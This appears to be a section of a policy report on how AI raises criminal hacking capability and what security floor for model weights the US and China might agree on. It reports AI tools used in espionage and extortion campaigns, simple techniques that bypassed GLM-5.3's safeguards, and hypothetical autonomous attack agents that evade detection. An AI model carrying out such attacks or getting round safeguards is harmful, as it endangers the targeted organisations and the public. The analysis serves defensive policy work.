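SL3's rule that labs install critical updates within two days has already lost some of its value. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working attacks for six Firefox releases from fixes that users had not yet received. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, RAND's upper limit for an amateur's spending on a whole operation. A lab that followed the rule would have been exposed anyway, because it had no update to install yet. An attacker who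 got into an employee's browser this way would still face SL3's limits on copying the weights.

### What AI has added to attackers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes hackers who used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to spy on technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), a news report, the tool did 80 to 90 percent of the work against about 30 organisations. Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) notes that the attackers breached only a small number of them.

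A gang could save labour in the same way. If people do only 10 to 20 percent of the work, a team can do five to ten times as much, so ten OC3 professionals could do the work of 50 to 100 people. The largest OC4 team has 100. The five-to-tenfold gain is a generous estimate, since AI may take over the routine work and leave the hardest parts to people. An OC4 team also has infrastructure and legal cover that a gang lacks.

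Criminals already use AI tools to carry out attacks. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, sometimes of more than $500,000. The company's September 2026 threat report described further cases. None of the known victims was a frontier lab, and most companies are much easier to steal from than a lab at SL3.

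Controlled tests give a better idea of how much a model can do alone. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, builds simulated company networks and measures how far into them a model gets. One exercise has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that preceded GLM-5.3, completed about 11 steps on average, at an estimated cost of $46 per attempt. Nobody defends these networks, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, so the results probably overstate what GLM-5.2 could do against a well-monitored lab.

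Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest improvements AISI had ever observed. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test how well models build exploits, and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches and 21 patches for the core of Windows. The model built eight working exploits from the Firefox patches and eight from the Windows patches, for which it could not see the source code.

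Turning a patch into an exploit used to require specialists who were hard to find. A syndicate could perhaps hire one or two, while an intelligence service could train hundreds. AI reduces the need for these specialists, whom criminals could not easily get with money alone. RAND's 2024 scores for OC3 depended partly on that shortage.

### How soon criminals get the same abilities

Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, so criminals could not sign up for it and had to wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) estimates the wait by comparing GLM-5.3 with the best closed models of earlier months.

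The lag that limits the value of stolen weights also gives labs time to strengthen their defences. When a lab discovers a new hacking ability in its own model, it has about six months from the model's release before any gang can use an equivalent without supervision. It may have more time if it tests the model long before release.

A security floor would have to change at a similar speed. If governments revised a list of measures every three years, criminals could by the end of each period be using models equivalent to closed ones released about two and a half years after the list was written. Labs could add defences sooner, but the least careful lab might do only what the list required.

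Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in the summer of 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's ability to build complete exploits with that of Mythos Preview. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. But CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had already judged in July that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, though well behind the strongest closed American models. It later ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models.

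Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who saw hackers on Russian-language forums already discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's restrictions. These discussions are evidence of criminal interest in the model, but not of successful attacks.

A gang also needs computers to run these models, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year. An OC3 group could also easily afford to rent more powerful chips.

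### Estimating the effect on risk

Benchmarks measure what a model can do, which is different from how much more harm attackers will cause. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to connect the two. For a given type of attack, they estimate expected yearly damage as:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

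They first estimate each factor without AI, using case studies and intelligence about past attacks, then estimate how it would change if attackers had a model with a particular benchmark score. The difference in expected damage is the uplift, the extra harm due to AI. Nine security experts gave estimates for one scenario, discussed their disagreements and revised their answers. AI models playing experts supplied estimates at larger scale, and a human expert checked them for implausible values. A computer then drew many combinations of values from the estimated ranges to produce a spread of possible outcomes.

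The method matters for a security floor because small changes multiply. In the earlier example with invented numbers, non-state groups stole 0.02 models a year under a lower-tier agreement. If AI raised the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes and the chance that an attempt succeeds by 50 percent each, thefts would rise by a factor of about 3.4, to nearly 0.07 a year. Each gang would be only moderately better at breaking in, but labs would face more than twice as many attempts.

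Murray and colleagues found that 2025 AI gave attackers uplift in seven of their nine scenarios. All four factors contributed, and neither weak nor strong attackers consistently benefited more. If that is right, gangs may become able to defeat SL3 without catching up with states, because states are improving too. This result is tentative. The study predates Mythos Preview, its human experts varied most in their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

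### Could a gang match an intelligence service?

Some researchers expect "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", AI systems that could plan and carry out attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without human help. Intelligence services would probably use them first, to run more operations with fewer people. As costs fell and the components became ordinary products, criminals could get these agents too, just as they got leaked state tools. A mid-level gang might then break into networks with skills that once belonged to the NSA's elite hackers.

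Besides hacking skill, such an agent would need the ability to obtain computing power, avoid detection and recover when defenders shut part of it down. A gang could do some of this work for it, but every contact between them would give investigators something to trace.

Forecasts of when this might happen rely on how fast models are improving. A Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder, used 291 hacking tasks and measured each task's length by how long people need to complete it. The best models of early 2026 could handle tasks of about three hours, and that length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At this rate, models could handle tasks that take a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, in late 2028. At the slower rate measured since 2019, a doubling every 9.8 months, they would reach that point in late 2030. Open-weight models would follow about half a year later.

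These dates could easily be wrong in either direction. When the researchers let one model use five times as many tokens, its task length rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, which alone would bring the earlier date forward to the start of 2028. But a long test task is easier than a real campaign against people who notice the intrusion and respond. The forecasts still suggest that a fixed SL3 list could become outdated within a few years, and labs take years to build some of the defences above it.

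### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025. After Mozilla got access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to better models and better techniques for directing them and filtering out false reports.

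According to Fasano and colleagues, defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software through Project Glasswing, which gave them early access to Mythos Preview. Open-weight models also help defenders. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate how an OpenAI model had breached it, because the safeguards on American frontier models had blocked its requests.

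Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. In late October 2026, makers of widely used software disclosed so many critical flaws that people called the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) cites reports that emergency response teams were strained, but considers this a sign that the system was working. Lambert expects a costly period of repair and argues that AI has so far accelerated existing risks without creating a new kind of disaster. An exploit is only one step in an attack. The Firefox exploits built with GLM-5.3, for example, would still have required someone to visit a malicious website.

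This is a reasonable reading of the autumn of 2026, though Lambert admits to being nervous about it. It concerns the whole economy, where most attackers give up on a difficult victim and try an easier one. But a frontier lab holds a file that a gang cannot get from an easier victim, so the gang has more reason to persist through every step.

Labs can also use their best models before anyone else and repair their own code the same day, though they can't repair a cloud provider's equipment or a chip's internal software as quickly. In software the lab controls, at least, AI probably helps a careful lab more than it helps the gangs attacking it. A slow lab may become more vulnerable to them each time a stronger open-weight model appears. Nobody has published figures on attempted break-ins at labs that could be used to check this judgement.

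Each repair may also remove a flaw that a spy service was using. Mozilla did 14 months' worth of repairs in April. If a service's secret Firefox flaws were as easy to find as the others, it lost about 15 percent of them that month, slightly more than the 13 percent it would normally expect to lose in a year. Spies probably choose flaws that are harder to find, so the true loss may be smaller. They can also use AI to look for replacements. Still, governments are losing some of their secret flaws whether or not they sign an agreement, so signing would add less to their losses.

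### What AI does not give a gang

A hacking model can't give a gang the legal powers that governments can use against suppliers and employees' families. It also helps only a little with placing someone inside a lab. It might get an impostor through a remote interview, but it can't give them a career history that would pass years of vetting.

Physical access is also hard to automate, because someone has to enter the building, plant a device and avoid arrest. An intelligence service with trained officers and diplomatic cover can attempt this repeatedly, while a gang may lose its best people on the first try.

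States' advantage in patience is less secure. An intelligence service can wait years for a recruit to be promoted, while a gang needs income. But a software agent costs little to leave running, so a gang could have one keep searching for an opening long after human hackers would have moved on.

AI would therefore strengthen gangs unevenly. A syndicate might reach OC4 in hacking but stay at OC3 in recruitment and physical operations. RAND's scale assigns one level to the whole operation, so it has no level for such a group.

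### Where the floor would have to move

To keep stopping these gangs, labs would first need SL4's defences against hacking, which include allowing only approved programs to run, employing people who can find zero-days and using hardware to limit outgoing data. Those data limits would have to be stricter than once seemed necessary, because *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that compression can make stolen weights 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss of quality. Labs could add SL4's protection against eavesdropping and its stricter personnel checks later. The hacking defences alone would still allow much of the spying that relies on people, but would obstruct remote hacking by states as well as by gangs.

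How much spies would lose depends on whether they improve as fast as criminals. In an invented example, an attacker's chance of success is its strength divided by the sum of its strength and the lab's. The gang starts with a strength of 1, and the state and the lab each start with 19.

| Situation | Gang's chance | State's chance |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 50% |
| Gang four times stronger; lab unchanged | 17% | 50% |
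| Gang and state four times stronger; lab unchanged | 17% | 80% |
| Gang four times stronger; lab strengthened to keep the gang at 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Gang and state four times stronger; lab strengthened to keep the gang at 5% | 5% | 50% |

If the lab follows a fixed list of security measures, its defences stay the same and the gang's chance of success more than triples. If the standard is defined by the attacker, the lab's defences keep up with the gang. Spies then succeed as often as before if AI has helped them as much as it has helped criminals, but less than half as often if it has helped only criminals. Murray and colleagues' results are closer to the case where AI helps both equally. The spread of skills that used to be scarce points towards the case where it helps only criminals, since elite services already had those skills.

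The second case would put a lower-tier agreement at risk. In the earlier example, the laggard stole 0.45 models a year at the lower tier. If its chance of success fell from 50 to 20 percent, it would steal 0.18 a year, the point at which it no longer gains from signing.

Stronger criminals would also make having no agreement worse. The 0.18 threshold rests on the assumption that, without an agreement, non-state groups steal 0.10 models a year. If they stole 0.145 a year instead, the laggard would do at least as well by signing, even if the agreement ended all its own spying. It would then have little reason to resist moving the floor towards SL4.

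Open-weight models complicate this because they strengthen gangs but also reduce the harm from a stolen closed model. If they halved that harm, the laggard would again refuse to sign unless it could steal more than 0.25 models a year. The laggard's willingness to accept a higher floor therefore depends on whether open-weight models improve gangs' hacking faster than they reduce the harm from a stolen model.

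## What could the United States and China actually agree on?

By late 2026, the two governments had started an AI dialogue and agreed to warn each other about serious incidents. A senior American official had also described a plan to keep the most powerful models from non-state actors. But the two governments' published statements on AI are short and set no standard for guarding model weights, so negotiators who wanted a minimum standard would have to write almost all of it themselves.

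### The official record

President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. During the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, according to TechCentral's *US, China to coordinate on AI threats* (2026). Bessent expected to fill the protocol with American practices and values and then "roll those out to the world".

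Neither government's official account confirmed this. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet on the summit, covers aircraft, soybeans and rare earths but doesn't mention AI. China's foreign ministry said only that the leaders had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the White House had not formally announced one at that point.

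The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington, and both governments published statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announcing a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026". The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text kept "AI". It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

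Xi came closer to the purpose of the lower tier in remarks at the White House. Sputnik's Chinese-language report *中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”* (2026) says he wanted the two countries to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, and to play to their strengths instead of putting up defences against each other. Xi was probably thinking of American export controls, but a Chinese negotiator could quote his words against an American plan for SL5 labs.

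On November 10, Bessent said the dialogue would probably cover ways to test advanced models before release and to keep humans in command of them (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said officials had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026). A week later, the governments had still not announced a separate date for the November exchange, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

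Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought some minimal guardrails would be good but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

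The next day, Bessent reported that the leaders had made a more specific agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It is unclear whether the governments counted the Shenzhen meeting as the promised November exchange or held a separate one.

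Neither the September passages on AI nor Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions model weights or a level of protection. The protocol that Bessent described in May comes closest, since labs can't keep models from terrorists without guarding the weights. But when Bessent described its aim in an interview, he didn't say what it would require of labs.

### Reporting stolen weights

The incident channel could be useful before the two countries agree on any standard. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the countries have no shared criteria for when to send a warning and no common understanding of how to respond. Either could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack. Theft of weights by a non-state group would be easier to define than most incidents, because whether a lab still has sole control of its files is a yes-or-no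 question.

An American lab might find that somebody has copied a model able to help with biological weapons. If a gang has it, China is in danger too, and Washington has good reason to warn Beijing within hours. But warning Beijing would also let Chinese intelligence know that the lab had noticed the theft, if its spies were the thieves. American officials might not know who has the model for months, so they would be tempted to wait.

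A narrow warning would reduce this problem. China would need to know what the model can do and when the stolen copy may have left the lab, but not how the lab detected the theft. The American government would first have to learn of the theft, which the reporting laws in force in 2026 don't guarantee.

### A floor leaves spying unmentioned

Phrases such as "best practices" and "minimum guardrails" suggest an agreement that sets a floor. The two governments would promise that their labs will meet at least SL3. The agreement would not mention espionage, so each government could keep spying on the other and arresting the other's spies.

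The two countries have made a similar bargain before. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would use hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies' commercial advantage. The agreement did not restrict espionage for national security. It set up a hotline and a dialogue on cybercrime, but no inspections.

The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that Chinese break-ins had fallen sharply, though the decline had begun a year before the agreement. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Whether a theft broke the promise depended on its purpose, which outsiders can rarely prove. Purpose would be even harder to prove for stolen model weights, because companies, armies and spies can all use the same file. A security floor avoids that difficulty by regulating how labs guard their weights, regardless of who might steal them or why.

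But a security floor gives a spy service no right to keep its access, which would last only until stronger protection became practical. If the SL5 Task Force meets its target of 2028 or 2029, an agreement signed in 2027 might preserve Chinese access to American training runs for only a year or two. Beijing would have no grounds to object if an American lab then moved to SL5, because the lab would be exceeding its obligations.

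### Why a ceiling would be hard to accept

A government that wanted to keep its ability to spy for longer would need a ceiling on security, with each side promising not to protect its labs above a certain level. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction have suggested this kind of understanding, in which states agree not to fortify their AI projects.

Nuclear arms control offers a partial precedent, because governments accepted limits on their own secrecy. Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's spy satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which the United States signed but never ratified, also restricted the encryption of missile test data where encryption would prevent verification.

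Those limits let each side count and measure the other's missiles, but not acquire them. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model itself, so a cap on how well labs can protect their weights would give the other side much more than the Cold War treaties did.

A ceiling would also weaken labs against everyone else. An unguarded network connection is as useful to North Korea or a well-equipped gang as to the treaty partner. As criminals improved, the ceiling would have to rise to keep them out, and the two governments would have to renegotiate it each time.

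Verifying a maximum level of security would be worse than verifying a minimum. To confirm that a lab was no better protected than SL3 allowed, inspectors would have to find its remaining weaknesses, and so would learn how to break in. The lab could still secretly add another layer of defence. If the other side's spies then failed to get in, their government could not complain without admitting to the attempt.

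An American president would have trouble explaining to Congress why US companies were forbidden to protect their most valuable property from a country that US prosecutors regularly accuse of economic espionage. A Chinese leader would have similar trouble explaining why Chinese labs must stay vulnerable to NSA spying.

A requirement to give notice would be easier to defend. Each government could promise to tell the other before a lab moved its most advanced training into an SL5 facility. The lab could still make the move, and the rival would lose its access but would not be taken by surprise. Building such a facility takes years and a lot of equipment, so the announcement would often confirm what the rival already suspected from satellite images and purchasing records. Notice might also trigger the sabotage that MAIM's supporters expect, so a government that feared sabotage would have a reason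 to stay quiet.

### American policy aims higher than the floor

A ceiling would also contradict existing American policy. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies to work with leading developers on protecting AI from malicious hackers, insiders and other threats. It also called for new technical standards for high-security data centres that military and intelligence agencies would use. The plan set no level of protection for commercial labs, but it was clearly meant to make them more secure.

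The Biden administration had come closer to a binding rule. Its January 2025 regulation on the spread of AI technology would have controlled exports of the most advanced closed model weights and set security conditions for foreign data centres that stored them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the regulation. In December, Congress used the annual defence law to order the Pentagon to create a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, which must address theft and risks from insiders and suppliers.

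This approach uses government purchasing to reach companies that want defence contracts without regulating the whole industry. An American promise to meet SL3 might have to rely on purchasing too. Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Most large American labs want government customers, but a lab that gives up its contract is no longer bound by the contract's conditions.

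Bessent's remarks after the summit fit the same policy. According to AsiaOne, he called the American technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including through rented computers abroad. A government that limits the chips China can buy is unlikely to tolerate the theft of models trained on those chips. It could still agree to a floor as protection from criminals while continuing to work towards SL5.

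### Three ways to design a floor

The two governments could choose among three broad designs. They differ mainly in how much each side has to show the other.

| Design | What the rival learns | What cheating looks like | How the rival might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel national standards, no inspection | The published rules and the labs they cover | An easy standard, an exempted lab or no enforcement | Leaks, former employees, reported thefts and its own spies |
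| A shared list of measures | The minimum defences in every lab, and perhaps audit results | Measures that exist on paper; copies of the weights kept outside the protected system | Inconsistent audits, or an incident that a listed measure should have prevented |
| Tests by a simulated criminal group | Whether labs pass; much more if it sees the full reports | Warning the lab in advance, using a model site or hiring weak testers | Random timing, common rules and testers who work in both countries |

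#### Parallel standards

Each country would adopt its own rules and declare that they meet a common aim, such as stopping criminal syndicates and insiders. China could build on level 3 of its existing cybersecurity standard, and the United States on the SL3 standard that RAND has been developing. Neither would have to accept the other's standard. This matters because Bessent spoke in May of spreading American values, which Beijing would be very unlikely to endorse.

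This design reveals so little that it proves almost nothing. The rival's spies might be the best-informed judges of a lab's security, since they would know if they had got in with tools that any gang could buy. But if their government complained, it would have to admit how it knew and would lose its access, so spies could detect cheating and it could still go uncorrected.

#### A shared list

A common list would be more precise. It could draw on RAND's SL3 benchmark, which includes numbers the two governments could compare, such as how many people may copy the weights and how quickly labs must install critical updates.

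The list should leave out details that would help an intruder, such as alert settings, building plans and the identities of suppliers. It can include the rule that at most 20 people may make copies, since a rival gains little from knowing that, but it should omit their names, which would help a rival a great deal. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings recommends starting the wider dialogue in a similar way, with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive.

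Each country's auditors could check its own labs and send the other government a short certificate. They could confirm that two people approved each copy, but it would be harder to tell whether the second person read the request. The most serious form of cheating would be keeping an undeclared copy, perhaps on a research cluster or at a government agency that the list didn't cover, where an auditor who inspects only the declared system would never see it. The list would also need frequent revision as criminals acquired better tools, and each revision would restart the argument about what to include.

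#### Tests by a simulated gang

Testers could instead try to steal a dummy file of the same size as a model's weights. They would start without access and work within RAND's OC3 limits on people, time and money. In a separate test, one tester would get an ordinary researcher's account and badge, because the lower tier has to stop insiders too. The tests would still omit some of what gangs do, because testers can't threaten an employee's family and few labs would let them offer real bribes.

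This design measures whether the defences work, but a single test provides little evidence. Suppose a lab is weak enough that a gang's attack has a 30 percent chance of success. One test would miss the weakness 70 percent of the time, and reducing the chance of missing it to below 5 percent would take nine independent tests. A much better lab, which stops 95 percent of such attacks, would still fail at least one of nine tests about 37 percent of the time. Negotiators would have to treat one failure as a reason to repair the flaw and test again, and accuse only labs that fail repeatedly or refuse to take these steps.

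Nine tests at the full OC3 budget of $1 million each would cost $9 million per lab, which a frontier developer can afford. Choosing the testers would be harder. Neither country would let the other's experts spend months looking for ways into its labs, since that would train them for espionage. Experts from a third country would be more acceptable, but they would become targets for both countries' spy services because their notes would describe weaknesses in every leading lab.

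In the most practical version, each country would use its own testers, and both governments would agree on the budget, the time allowed and what counts as success. They would exchange only the number of tests and failures. Each government could choose which lab the other tests next from a declared list, which would make it harder to prepare one good site for show. Testers could still be lenient. A perfect record would be a warning sign, since even the good lab in the example should fail about one test in 20.

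Parallel standards are the easiest to agree on, and they could lead to the other two designs. If each government first had to decide which labs to cover and who would enforce the rules, negotiators could compare those decisions when they later discussed common measures or tests.

### Who expects more than dialogue

Rubio's comments reflect modest expectations for the talks. He told reporters that China's system would always act in its own best interest, and called the exchanges a work in progress. People who share this view doubt that either country would accept rules that slowed its AI industry, or that it would trust the other's reports about its labs. Bessent gave another reason for doubt in May, when he said that there would probably be no discussions if China were ahead. If China is negotiating because it is behind, its interest could fade as it catches up. The United States might also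 lose interest if its lead became more secure.

How the talks are organised gives some support to this caution. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts to an earlier meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Trade negotiators held the first session of the new dialogue. Discussing how many people may copy a weight file requires security engineers on both sides, and the subject could easily become a bargaining chip in a dispute over tariffs or processors. Brookings also lists the treatment of open-source models and the link to chip export controls among the issues the dialogue has yet to settle.

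Others see limited talks as useful in themselves. After the September summit, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make stability between the countries more durable (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Officials from the two countries would be better placed to handle a stolen model if they already knew one another.

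Supporters of binding limits think this does not address the main danger. In 2024, Western and Chinese scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing called for red lines that no AI system should cross, including helping with weapons of mass destruction and carrying out serious autonomous cyberattacks. Researchers at MIRI went further in 2025, drafting a treaty that would cap the computing power used for training and place large groups of AI chips under monitoring. They argue that competition will weaken voluntary restraint, and that a superintelligent system could be catastrophic even if nobody stole it.

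A security floor would not satisfy people who want limits on training, since it protects models from theft but leaves their owners free to build more dangerous ones. But it would be easier to sustain than those limits, because a country could gain a decisive lead by secretly breaking a cap on training, whereas secretly neglecting SL3 would save it some money and time while making its own labs easier for terrorists to rob.

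A government might still be tempted to cheat, because it would keep all the savings while its rival shared the danger. That is the main reason to include some checking, even in an agreement both governments want to keep. The leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could begin with the incident channel, by agreeing that each side must report the theft of a powerful model's weights by a non-state group.
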